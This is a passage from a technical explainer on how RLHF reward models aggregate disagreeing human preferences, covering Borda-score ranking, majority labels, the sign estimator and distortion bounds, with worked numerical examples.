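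A defender of the usual model could say that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts weakly prefers A, and that training should treat the choices that way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations, but not when it comes from wording or the order of presentation. They also doubt that carelessness explains all the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. They leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models.

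Wu's study of *choice blindness* raises a related doubt. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some defended the rejected response in detail. But the swap came after the choice, and the page didn't show the two responses side by side, so the result may reflect people's memory of a choice more than the preference behind it.

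### What remains if the premise fails

Unless raters make fewer errors when more is at stake, there is no reason to expect noisier choices to bring the vote closer to average utility. If errors are equally common whatever the stakes, the vote follows the majority. If errors depend on attention, wording or the rater's personality, the vote may follow neither the majority nor the average.

Whatever causes the noise, no rater can count for more than one vote, because A's win rate is the average of the raters' probabilities of choosing A, and each probability lies between 0 and 1. A minority with strong preferences can therefore outweigh the majority only if the majority's choices are noisy enough. For example, if 30% of raters always choose B, A loses only if the other 70% choose A less than 71.4% of the time on average.

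Pooled votes don't show how hesitant the majority are, because noise and disagreement can produce the same split. According to Wu, researchers and raters agreed on about 63% of the pairs in Anthropic's dataset. If the researchers and raters come from the same population, that figure fits a 24.5% error rate and a 24.5% dissenting minority equally well. *Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* makes the general point that pooled comparisons, however many there are, can't identify both the make-up of the groups and the preferences within them. Repeating a pair with the same rater would help distinguish noise from disagreement, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats.

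## What a reward model ranks when there are many responses

When raters compare only two responses, the one that wins more than half of the votes gets the higher score. A third response can reverse that order even if nobody changes their mind about the first two. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each rater reliably chooses the response they prefer:

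| | Win rate against A | Win rate against B | Win rate against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins a majority against both B and C, so it is the Condorcet winner. But a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair scores B highest, 0.31 above A and 1.55 above C. Without C in the data, it scores A highest, 0.41 above B. Tuning magnifies the change. With λ at 0.1 and a reference model that produces each available response equally often, the tuned policy answers with B more than 95% of the time if the data included C, and with A 98% of the time if it didn't.

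### Scores follow the average win rate

The fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as the last column of the table. A response's average win rate against the comparison pool is called its *Borda score*, after Jean-Charles de Borda, whose eighteenth-century voting rule gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda scores when every pair is equally likely to come up. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof of a more general version, in which both responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. They trace its central equation to a 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

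Let D(z) be the probability of drawing response z for a comparison, and let P(y over z) be the win rate of y over z, with a comparison of y against itself counting as half a win. Raising the score r(y) slightly lowers the loss on comparisons that y wins and raises it on those that y loses. Adding up these effects gives the slope of the average loss:

slope for r(y) = D(y) × Σ D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)]

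where the sum runs over all responses z. At the best fit the slope is zero for every response, so

Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y over z)

The right side is the Borda score of y. The left side is the average win rate that the model predicts for y. It equals f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for every response, because all responses are compared against the same pool, and it always increases with t. The fitted scores therefore rank the responses in the same order as the Borda scores.

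The fit reproduces each response's average win rate but not its win rates against individual responses. In the example, the model predicts that A beats B 42% of the time and C 78% of the time. The true figure is 60% in both cases, which is also the average of the two predictions. The proof uses only the win rates, so it holds whether or not raters choose reliably.

The Borda result assumes that each response can have any score. Real reward models score features that responses share, so changing one response's score changes others. If length were the only feature and raters mostly preferred shorter responses, the model would score the shorter response higher even in a pair where everyone preferred the longer one. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that this kind of failure can also happen with many features. The Borda result therefore describes the target of training when the model is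 flexible enough, and a real model may miss it.

### What third responses reveal about strength

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score equals its average percentile across the raters' individual rankings of the pool. A rater who places many other responses between B and a lower-ranked A therefore raises B's score relative to A's more than a rater who places B directly above A.

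In the example, the 60% who prefer A place B directly behind it, while the 40% who prefer B place C in between. The reward model treats the extra place as a stronger preference. Whether it really is stronger depends on the utilities, and both of the following populations produce exactly the rankings above:

| | Minority has more at stake: utility for the 60%, for the 40% | Average | Majority has more at stake: utility for the 60%, for the 40% | Average |
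|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 6 | 10, 0 | 6 |
| B | 9, 10 | 9.4 | 1, 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0, 5 | 2 | 0, 1 | 0.4 |

When the minority has more at stake, the median utility difference favours A by 1 unit, but the mean favours B by 3.4. The reward model also ranks B first, even though every rater always chooses the response they prefer, so their choices don't reveal how much they gain or lose. When the majority has more at stake, the votes are the same, so the reward model still ranks B first, although B's average utility is less than a quarter of A's.

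Percentiles would be a perfect substitute for utilities if every rater's utilities were spread evenly over the same range. More often, there are probably many middling responses and a few very good or very bad ones. Few responses then fall between a good one and an excellent one, so their percentiles differ only a little. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda score gives extreme utilities too little weight in this case.

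The paper's main example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. The company trains it on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to provide less of this information. Its answers become slightly better for most customers, but low-income students lose information they need to see how they can afford college, so average utility falls. This happens because income affects the customers' choices but the reward model doesn't receive it, which the paper calls *hidden context*.

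If the data contain only two responses, one that mentions the grant and one that doesn't, the majority's preference wins and the grant is left out. With a larger pool, the outcome is less certain. Suppose 80% of the customers are high-income, and they rank 1% of the pool between the two responses. The response that mentions the grant then scores higher if low-income students rank more than about 4% of the pool between the two, since 20% of 4% equals 80% of 1%. A varied pool could easily meet that condition, but a pool of paraphrases of the two responses wouldn't, because both groups would rank the same share of it between them.

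### When the order matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a condition under which the fitted scores do rank responses by average utility. The difference between a rater's utility for a response and that response's average utility must have the same distribution for every response and be independent across responses. Some raters must also be close enough to indifference that a small advantage in average utility would change their votes.

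The deviations can be skewed, provided that they follow the same distribution for every response. The difference between two independent draws from one distribution is symmetric around zero, so the response with the higher average wins more than half of the votes against the other. It also does at least as well as the other against any third response, because the two differ only in their averages, so its Borda score is higher.

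Deviations for real responses are seldom independent and identically distributed. Someone who likes one short answer more than most people do will probably like other short answers more too, so the deviations aren't independent. In the admissions example, their distributions also differ, since customers disagree far more about grant information than about general advice. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a reward model may still rank the responses correctly when the condition isn't met.

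One might hope that the order is at least safe when the majority and the average agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues rule this out with an example:

| | Utility for 60% of raters | Utility for 30% | Utility for 10% | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

A has more than twice the average utility of B or C and beats each of them with 60% of the vote, yet the reward model ranks B first, so training here follows neither the mean nor the median. B ranks first because 90% of raters prefer it to C. They prefer it by only 1 unit, but a 1-unit preference counts as much as a 7-unit preference for A over B.

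The same paper tests the theorem in a simulation whose options are numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility is the number itself. From 0.8 up, it is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, depending on a variable that the model doesn't receive. Average utility therefore always equals the number, so 1 is the best option. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than average utility. By the formula, an option just below 0.8 has a Borda score of about 0.9, while the best option has 0.55, the same as an option with an average utility of 0.45. Majority votes between options below 0.8 and those from 0.8 up are always tied, so they don't help to choose between the two groups.

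An experiment with real text is less decisive. Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's public comparisons, some labelled for helpfulness and some for harmlessness, and had GPT-3.5 relabel half of them by the opposite criterion, so that the prompt no longer revealed which criterion applied. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to extract harmful content. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, a model trained on the harmlessness labels for 4%, and a model trained on both for 25%. A single reward model clearly blends criteria when its input doesn't show which one applies. But almost any way of blending them would give a figure between 4% and 52%, so the result doesn't single out the Borda rule.

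### Which responses go into the pool

Since a Borda score is an average over opponents, it changes with the mix of opponents. In the 60/40 example, let c be the share of C among the responses drawn for comparison. The Borda score of B minus that of A is

0.4c − 0.1(1 − c) = 0.5c − 0.1

so B comes first if C makes up more than 20% of the pool, and A comes first if it makes up less. The split between A and B within the rest of the pool has no effect on this.

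Developers usually get responses by sampling from a language model, which may word the same answer in many ways. With one copy of each response, C is a third of the pool and B comes first. Adding three paraphrases of B, which raters like exactly as much as the original, reduces C to a sixth of the pool and puts A first. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others in the pool. The correction depends on a measure of similarity, which the developer has to choose.

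The ranking depends on which pairs raters compare as well as on which responses are in the pool. Suppose raters never compare A with C. A's average win rate is then 60%, all of it from comparisons with B, and B's is 70%. But the reward model ranks A first, because only the comparisons between A and B now affect their order, and A wins 60% of them. The theorem doesn't apply here, since A and B no longer face the same opponents. Similarly, Xing finds that when raters' choices are close to random, the fitted scores depend as much on which pairs raters see, and how often, as on what the responses are worth.

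A third response also lets raters influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who rank A first pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, so the majority's favourite would rank first. This is a well-known weakness of Borda's rule in elections, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that preference training shares it. In practice, a rater would need to know which responses are serious rivals, which is hard to tell when comparing one pair at a time.

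### One rater per pair

In the 60/40 example, reward learning fails two common standards for respecting majorities. *Condorcet consistency* requires any Condorcet winner to rank first. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists. Here that ranking is A, B, C. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proves that reward learning meets both standards if, for a given prompt, every pair of responses has a verdict from exactly one rater. Different raters may judge different pairs, and the verdicts may form cycles.

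The proof follows from the Borda result. With one verdict per pair, every recorded win rate is 0% or 100%, so ranking by average win rate means ranking by number of wins. A response that has won all its comparisons has more wins than any other. If a ranking of n responses agrees with every verdict, the responses have n − 1 wins, n − 2 wins and so on down to zero, and the scores reproduce that ranking. Even with one verdict per pair, three verdicts that form a cycle produce equal scores, so a response may not rank above one that it beat in their only recorded comparison.

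Many datasets do satisfy the assumption. If each prompt has only two responses, one rater per pair is enough. For InstructGPT, the tuned GPT-3 described earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had one contractor rank the four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons with one verdict each. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* argues that this is normal because a second rater for every comparison would double the cost. It doesn't count datasets, but the survey of public datasets mentioned earlier suggests the same.

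As noted earlier, though, the majority in such data is a majority of one. If a different, randomly chosen rater from the 60/40 population judges each pair, there are three possible results:

- With probability 40%, the rater who compares A with B prefers B. Since everyone prefers B to C, B wins both of its comparisons and comes first.
- With probability 36%, A wins both of its comparisons and comes first.
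- With probability 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so all three get the same score.

Every one of these datasets satisfies the assumption, yet B comes first more often than the response that most people prefer to it.

If one contractor ranks all three responses, as in Ouyang and colleagues' work, A comes first 60% of the time. But developers fit a single reward model to all their prompts. When similar choices recur across thousands of prompts, with a different contractor for each, the model can learn from what the responses have in common. The pooled comparisons then approach the win rates in the table at the start of this section, and B comes first again. One judgment per pair gives a noisy sample of the population's Borda scores. Collecting more prompts reduces the noise, but the estimates still approach Borda scores rather than majority preferences.

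So the assumption is realistic, but it doesn't show that reward models follow what most people prefer. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* itself calls the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", because it results from cost limits and could disappear if developers paid for several raters per pair.

### Majority-vote labels

Pairwise win rates are enough to calculate some voting rules besides Borda's. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position in each voter's ranking, Borda's is essentially the only one that can be calculated from these win rates. But the win rates are also enough to calculate the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by how many others each one beats in a majority vote.

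*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* shows that a small change makes a reward model follow the Copeland rule. Several raters judge each pair, and the developer keeps one label, the majority's choice. The loss becomes

loss = − Σ log σ(r(majority's choice) − r(other response))

with one term for each pair. In the 60/40 example A has two majority wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. If every rater has a complete and consistent ranking, this version satisfies both majority standards. It also ranks a response above any other that every rater likes less, and puts a response first if more than half of the raters rank it first.

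This makes training more median-like. When raters choose reliably and there are no ties, each label records only the sign of the median utility difference for its pair. If raters choose less reliably, a large panel's label records the sign of the smoothed median. A Condorcet winner now ranks first whichever other responses are in the pool, so adding or removing C can't change the order of A and B.

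Scores can also end up much further apart when the reward model is trained on majority labels instead of vote shares. With vote shares, a 51 to 49 vote on a single pair would give the winner a lead of 0.04. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so only a penalty on large scores or the end of training limits the lead. Tuning may then favor a response with 51% support as strongly as one that everyone prefers.

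Majority labels can raise or lower average utility. In the population whose minority has more at stake, they replace B with A, which lowers the average from 9.4 to 6. In the population whose majority has more at stake, they raise the average from 1.4 to 6, and in Siththaranjan and colleagues' example they raise it from 2.8 to 6.

Many prominent systems already use majority labels. How closely these labels follow the majority of the population depends on how many raters are behind each one. Suppose a fresh panel judges every pair and the developer pools the labels over many similar prompts. The majority of a three-person panel drawn from the 60/40 population prefers A to B 64.8% of the time, and A to C equally often. A's average win rate in the labels is then 64.8% and B's is 67.6%, so B still ranks first. With five-person panels, A's average rises to 68.3% and B's falls to 65.9%, so A ranks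 first.

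## When the majority and the average agree

Majority labels raise average utility in some populations and lower it in others, and the votes don't show which. If raters choose reliably, the majority and the average can disagree about a pair of responses only when the utility differences are *skewed*, meaning spread unevenly around their mean. In the 70–30 example, the mean difference is −0.5. The 70 raters who gain 1 unit are 1.5 above the mean, and the 30 who lose 4 are 3.5 below it. The large losses pull the mean below zero, while the median stays at +1.

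The mean and the median of any set of numbers are never more than one standard deviation apart. So if A's average lead over B is larger than the standard deviation of the raters' differences, a majority prefers A however skewed the differences are. In the 70–30 example, the standard deviation is 2.3 and the average lead is only 0.5, so skew can reverse the result. A developer who has only the votes usually can't make this check. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the usual kind of estimator, which minimises an average loss, can't in general recover the variance of raters' utility differences from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

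### Why symmetry makes the vote follow the average

Let t be the average utility of A minus that of B. Each rater's own utility difference is t + e, where e is that rater's deviation from the average. There is *symmetric disagreement* about the pair if every deviation e is as common as its opposite, −e. Proposition 2 of Aouad and colleagues then says that A wins more than half of the comparisons exactly when t is above zero. They prove it for β = 1, but the argument works for any choice sharpness:

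1. The win rate of A is g(t), the average over raters of σ(β(t + e)).
2. Suppose t is zero, and match each rater who has deviation e with one who has −e. Their chances of choosing A are σ(βe) and σ(−βe), which add up to 1. Every matched pair therefore gives A one vote out of two on average, so g(0) = 1/2.
3. The logistic function always rises, so g(t) rises with t. It is above one half when t is positive and below one half when t is negative.

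Suppose half the raters gain 3.5 units from A and the other half lose 2.5, so that t is 0.5 and the deviations are +3 and −3. At β = 1, the first half choose A 97.1% of the time and the second half 7.6%, which gives A 52.3% of the votes. Perfectly reliable raters would split evenly, but noisy raters favour the option with the higher average value because those with less at stake make slightly more mistakes.

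Symmetry keeps the smoothed median equal to the mean at every β, so the movement from mean to median described earlier doesn't happen. This holds even if sharpness varies between raters, provided that it has the same distribution among those with deviation e as among those with −e.

The symmetry has to hold for the *difference* between the two responses. Aouad and colleagues state their assumption for each response separately, which isn't quite enough, as three equally common types of rater show:

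| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Utility of B | 4.1 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| A minus B | +0.9 | +0.9 | −2.1 | −0.1 |

The deviations for A are 0, +1 and −1, and those for B are −1, 0 and +1, so each row of utilities is symmetric around its own average. But the differences between A's and B's utilities are skewed, and at β = 1 A wins 51.0% of the votes despite its lower average. The proof needs a stronger condition, that the whole pattern of a rater's deviations is as common as the opposite pattern. Aouad and colleagues assume this where they model utility as a weighted sum of features. It holds whenever the raters' utility vectors follow a Gaussian distribution, a standard way for economists to model varied tastes.

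### Why one reward model can still get it wrong

Symmetry makes the majority right about every pair, but a reward model has to fit all the pairs with one set of scores. In the following example half the raters love A and half dislike it, while everyone agrees about B and C. The win rates assume β = 1:

| | Utility for each half | Average utility | Win rate against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
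|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2, −1.8 | 2.2 | – | 50.4% | 57.0% | 53.7% |
| B | 2, 2 | 2 | 49.6% | – | 88.1% | 68.9% |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 43.0% | 11.9% | – | 27.5% |

A has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to B and to C. But a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks responses by average win rate, so it puts B first. People disagree about A, so its win rate over C is close to one half, whereas they agree about B, which beats C by a large margin. The simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, with options from 0 to 1, also had symmetric disagreement, and its scores failed in the same way.

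Aouad and colleagues give a counterexample with two features, which can be called accuracy and brevity. Half the raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity −1, and the other half give them 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 on accuracy and 0 on brevity, so the best reward model would ignore brevity. The raters who dislike brevity have the longer utility vector, which makes their choices more predictable, and standard training counts predictable raters less. The formula gives the fitted model a weight of 0.23 on brevity for every 1 on accuracy. Its weight vector is 13° away from the true average, and it puts about 7% of pairs in the wrong order.

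In one such pair, the first response leads by 0.1 on accuracy and trails by 1 on brevity. It wins 51.9% of the votes and is better by 0.1 on average, but the reward model scores it 0.13 lower than the second, up to a positive scale factor.

The error arises because the logistic loss depends on how closely the model matches the size of every win rate, not just on which response wins. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the fit is the Bradley–Terry model closest in KL divergence to the real choice probabilities. When raters differ, even the closest model may reproduce none of those probabilities exactly. It can then put a near-tie in the wrong order because doing so improves the fit on pairs with lopsided votes.

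Standard training does find the right direction under a stricter kind of symmetry. If the features are independent and equally spread, it is enough that raters at every level of concern for accuracy are evenly divided over brevity. Aouad and colleagues call this condition "quite stringent". The counterexample fails it because everyone who cares about accuracy dislikes brevity.

### Counting wrongly ordered pairs

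Their alternative, the *sign estimator*, changes only the loss. It replaces the logistic loss with a count of errors:

loss = number of comparisons in which r(rejected) > r(chosen)

Every wrongly ordered comparison counts as one error, however far apart the scores are. In the accuracy and brevity example, putting the first response higher produces 48.1 errors per 100 comparisons, and the opposite order produces 51.9. So for any single pair, the majority's order produces fewer errors.

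If disagreement is symmetric, ranking responses by average utility puts every pair in the order the majority prefers. A reward model that reproduces this ranking therefore contradicts as few comparisons as possible on every pair. When each response can have any score and every pair is equally common, minimising the number of contradicted comparisons is the same as the *Kemeny rule* in voting theory, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes.

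The count is hard to minimise directly. A small change to the model usually leaves every pair in the same order, so the loss doesn't move and the training algorithm can't tell which way to go. Aouad and colleagues use a smooth substitute, which in terms of errors is

cost of a comparison = σ(k × (r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Training starts with k at 1 and raises it gradually to a maximum of 15. If the rejected response scores 0.5 too high, the loss for that comparison is 0.62 at first and more than 0.999 at the end. If the order is right by the same margin, the loss falls from 0.38 to less than 0.001. The total loss therefore changes gradually with the scores at first, and by the end it is close to a count of the comparisons ordered wrongly. Training is not guaranteed to find the best model, because minimising that count exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in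 every case.

Machine learning researchers usually avoid such problems by using a *convex* loss, a bowl-shaped function without false low points. The logistic loss is the most familiar substitute for counting errors, but using it here would bring back standard training. Other convex losses have a related problem, because they can't penalise errors and also level off as an error grows. The logistic loss is 0.74 for an error of 0.1 and 4.02 for an error of 4, so training may produce several small errors to avoid one large one. Aouad and colleagues point out that the usual justification for convex substitutes assumes that some available model fits the choice probabilities correctly, which isn't true when raters differ.

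Under symmetry and some technical conditions, the angle between the learned utility vector and the true average shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons. In the proof, this exponent comes from balancing the rise in expected loss against random variation in that loss. A model that is off by a small angle α misorders a share of pairs proportional to α. These pairs are near-ties, with majority margins also proportional to α, so the expected loss rises by only about α². The random variation is about √(α/n). The two are equal when α is proportional to n^(−1/3).

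Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many comparisons. A correctly specified logistic model would need only four times as many, but when raters differ, the standard fit may converge to the wrong answer. According to Aouad and colleagues, the error of the best earlier methods for disagreement this general shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/d), where d is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

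The sign estimator recovers the order of average utilities but not the distances between them. If utility is a weighted sum of features, only the overall scale is missing, and adjusting the penalty λ during tuning can compensate for that. For more general utilities, two reward models that give the same order may lead to different tuned policies.

### What happens when disagreement is skewed

Without symmetry, the sign estimator follows the majority of recorded choices even when the other option has the higher average value. In the 70–30 example at β = 1, it ranks A first, the same mistake that standard training makes.

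The new loss can also do worse than the old one. In the earlier 60/40 example, it ranks A first instead of B because the ranking A, B, C contradicts the fewest votes. Like majority labels, it therefore lowers average utility in the population whose minority has more at stake.

Aouad and colleagues criticise standard training for giving strong preferences too little influence, but their method doesn't measure strength either. It works when preferences are distributed symmetrically, because strong preferences on one side then balance equally strong ones on the other.

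The win rate for a pair can't show whether this balance exists. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) try to recover the average by having raters compare the same pair several times, without restricting how utilities vary. They note that Aouad and colleagues rely on symmetry instead.

### A test with simulated raters

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on artificial raters whose average utility they could calculate. They took 200 personas from a collection of about 2,500 "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to roughly 500 survey questions. The 43,834 response pairs came from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. For each persona and pair, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of the person's survey answers, asked which response that person would find more helpful, and recorded the probability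 the model gave to each option. For two replies to someone with a mean boss, one persona had an 85% probability of preferring the first, while another had a 50% probability.

The researchers then fitted a utility vector with 2,880 weights to each persona's probabilities and treated the mean of the 200 vectors as the truth. To imitate ordinary preference data, they drew personas and pairs at random and generated a single choice each time. With a training set of about 200,000 comparisons, the 2025 version of the paper reports these averages over 20 runs:

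| | Standard training | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the average utility vector | 63.2° | 41.6° |
| Pairs in a different order from average utility | 11.6% | 8.2% |

Wrongly ordered pairs fell by 29% according to these figures. The paper's main text reports a fall from roughly 13% to less than 8%, which it rounds to a 40% reduction. The plain-language summary of the 2026 version also mentions tests on real human feedback and says that the method predicts preferences more accurately than standard training.

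An angle of 41.6° is still a large error. If response pairs differed equally in all directions, the model would put 23% of them in the wrong order. The actual figure is much lower, probably because real responses seldom differ in many of the directions the model gets wrong.

Another method in the comparison sorts raters into groups, fits a reward model to each group and averages the results. It requires a record of who made each choice. With two groups it beat standard training, but it did worse with three or five and never matched the sign estimator.

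The personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so Aouad and colleagues take the result as a sign that the method is robust. It does show that exact symmetry isn't necessary. They also made the personas disagree more by stretching every deviation from the average to as much as 3.5 times its original size. Both methods got worse, but the sign estimator's advantage grew. It put 11.2% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 18.2% for the other method. Stretching all deviations by the same factor makes disagreement larger but not more skewed, so this doesn't test symmetry, the assumption that matters most.

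Simulated raters also can't show how much real people gain or lose. The utilities in this experiment come from GPT-4o-mini's probabilities, so a persona has a strong preference only when the language model is confident about its choice. This assumes that people choose more reliably when more is at stake, which is disputed. If an answer would seriously harm a few people, but the model predicts only a mild preference against it, the "true" average won't reflect how severe the harm is.

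The personas may also be too similar. For a randomly chosen pair of responses, two personas' choice probabilities differed by only 10 percentage points on average. Earlier work on the digital twins found that language models could predict people's answers to unseen survey questions with about 88% accuracy, but answering a survey is different from judging a chatbot's reply.

### How skewed real disagreement is

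Testing for skew requires several people to score the same responses on a scale. One could then count how often the order by mean score differs from the order that most raters favour. There is no established figure for this, although some of the necessary data exist.

In OpenAssistant, a dataset built by volunteers, at least three people evaluated each message. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) explains that the project collected ratings for qualities such as creativity and politeness, and that it combined people's rankings of replies using a voting rule based on pairwise majorities. In HelpSteer2, another public dataset, raters scored each response on five attributes using a five-point scale, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024).

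Raters disagree in studies of such data, but disagreement alone is little evidence of skew. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), human scores differed by 1.08 points on average from the rounded mean of three raters' scores. A gap of that size could come from symmetric disagreement or from a few very low scores. About 80% of the responses in that paper scored above 4, meaning better than average on its scale. When scores are near the top of a scale, raters have more room to be harsh than generous, which would skew the scores downwards. But if two responses share the same skew, much of it may cancel in the difference between their scores.

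*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted disagreements between raters into ten categories and traced most of them to unclear tasks or the style of the response, not to random error. Differences over style can be strong or lopsided. As the earlier example of answer lengths showed, one rater whose wishes are far from everyone else's can be enough to make the majority's favourite differ from the response that is best on average.

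A count of conflicts between the mean and the majority would also need a baseline, because small panels produce conflicts by chance. If utility differences follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the mean and the majority of a three-person panel conflict on about 16% of pairs, even though the population is symmetric. Larger panels would help distinguish real skew from chance.

Some of the skew in a set of scores may also come from the rating format. *HelpSteer2-Preference* cites research from 2000 in which people gave fewer extreme answers when ranking items than when rating them.

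Rating scales can also hide skew, because they limit how large a loss a rater can report. Suppose 85 raters gain 1 unit from A and 15 lose 40. The mean difference is −5.15. On a five-point scale, two ratings can differ by at most 4 points. If each unit counts as one point up to that limit, each loss of 40 is recorded as 4, and the recorded mean is +0.25. The mean score then agrees with the majority, although A is much worse on average.

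## How much average utility can be lost

As noted earlier, the loss of average utility has no upper limit if a minority's losses can be of any size. If utilities do lie within fixed limits, and raters choose more reliably when more is at stake, the average can fall only so far below the best possible. Gölz and colleagues calculate how far, on these assumptions:

- Every rater's utility for every response lies between 0 and 1.
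- A rater chooses A over B with probability σ(β × utility difference), with the same β for everyone.
- The number of raters is unlimited. In the basic case, each compares one pair and nobody records who they are.
- The method handles one prompt at a time and can give each response any score.

The loss is measured by *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility a method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average utility, while one with a distortion of 2 can achieve as little as half of it. Voting theorists have used the same measure since 2006 for election rules that receive only rankings.

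The 70–30 example fits this scale if we divide its utilities by 4 and give each group's less preferred response a utility of 0:

| | Utility for 70 raters | Utility for 30 raters | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.175 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

The new unit is four times as large, so the old β = 1 becomes β = 4, and A still wins 51.7% of the votes. A policy that always answers A therefore gets an average utility of 0.175 when 0.3 was possible, a ratio of 1.71.

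### Why no method can avoid some loss

A different training method can't always fix this, because the votes may not contain the necessary information. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem arises with only two responses unless choice probabilities rise linearly with the utility difference. Suppose that β = 5, 42% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 58% value A at 0 and B at 0.35. The first group choose A 99.3% of the time and the second group choose B 85.2% of the time, so the vote is tied, although A's average utility is 0.42 and B's is 0.20. The vote would also be tied if nobody cared which response they got, or if A and B swapped places in the first population.

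Gölz and colleagues turn this into a limit on every possible method. In their population, a small minority value one special response, S, at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values S at 0 and each of the others at a tiny amount ε. They choose the size of the minority so that S wins exactly half of its comparisons:

minority share = (σ(βε) − 1/2) / (σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1)

With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the proof works like this:

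1. The minority choose S over another response 99.33% of the time. The majority, who are almost indifferent, choose S 48.75% of the time.
2. A minority of 2.47% is enough to make these cancel out, since 0.0247 × 0.9933 + 0.9753 × 0.4875 = 0.5.
3. Comparisons between two ordinary responses are also tied, because each rater likes both equally. The whole dataset therefore looks like a series of fair coin flips.
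4. S has an average utility of 0.0247. Each other response has an average of 0.9753 × 0.01, or 0.00975, so S is 2.53 times as good.
5. Any of the responses could have been S without changing the data. With m responses, every method must therefore choose S with probability 1/m or less in at least one version of the problem.

If a method picks S exactly that often, the ratio is 1.43 with two responses, 2.20 with ten and 2.50 with a hundred. As the number of responses grows and ε shrinks, it approaches

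K = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

The number 2.53 comes from the shape of the logistic function. A preference of 0.01 moves a majority rater's choice probability by about 0.0125, or 1.25 per unit of utility. A preference of 1 moves a minority rater's choice probability by only 0.493, because a probability can't exceed 1. The majority's utility therefore counts 2.53 times as much per unit (1.25/0.493).

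If each rater compares several pairs, the argument no longer covers every method, since the pattern of one person's choices could help identify S. But Gölz and colleagues prove the same limit for any method that picks a *Condorcet loser*, a response that loses to every other, with probability at most 1/m. They lower S's win rates very slightly, which makes S the Condorcet loser even though it still has the highest average utility. The limit still applies to standard reward learning.

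### What a win rate implies about the average

The votes contain some information about average utility. To extract it, Gölz and colleagues bound the logistic curve above and below with straight lines, because the average of a straight-line function depends only on the average utilities.

Take β = 5 again, and let u(A) and u(B) be one rater's utilities. If the rater prefers A, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, which rises by 1.25 per unit. If the rater prefers B, the curve lies below the chord that joins its midpoint to its lower end, which has a slope of 0.493. So the probability of choosing A is at most

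- 0.5 + 1.25 × (u(A) − u(B)) for a rater who prefers A
- 0.5 + 0.493 × (u(A) − u(B)) for a rater who prefers B

Since no utility is negative, both expressions are at most 0.5 + 1.25 u(A) − 0.493 u(B). Averaging over all raters gives

win rate of A ≤ 0.5 + 1.25 × average utility of A − 0.493 × average utility of B

If A wins at least half of the votes, B's average utility is at most 2.53 times A's. So for a single pair, following the majority never does worse than the unavoidable limit K. In the rescaled 70–30 example, where β = 4, the limit is 2.07 and the actual ratio is 1.71.

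Swapping A and B gives a lower bound on the win rate:

win rate of A ≥ 0.5 + 0.493 × average utility of A − 1.25 × average utility of B

### The loss from standard training

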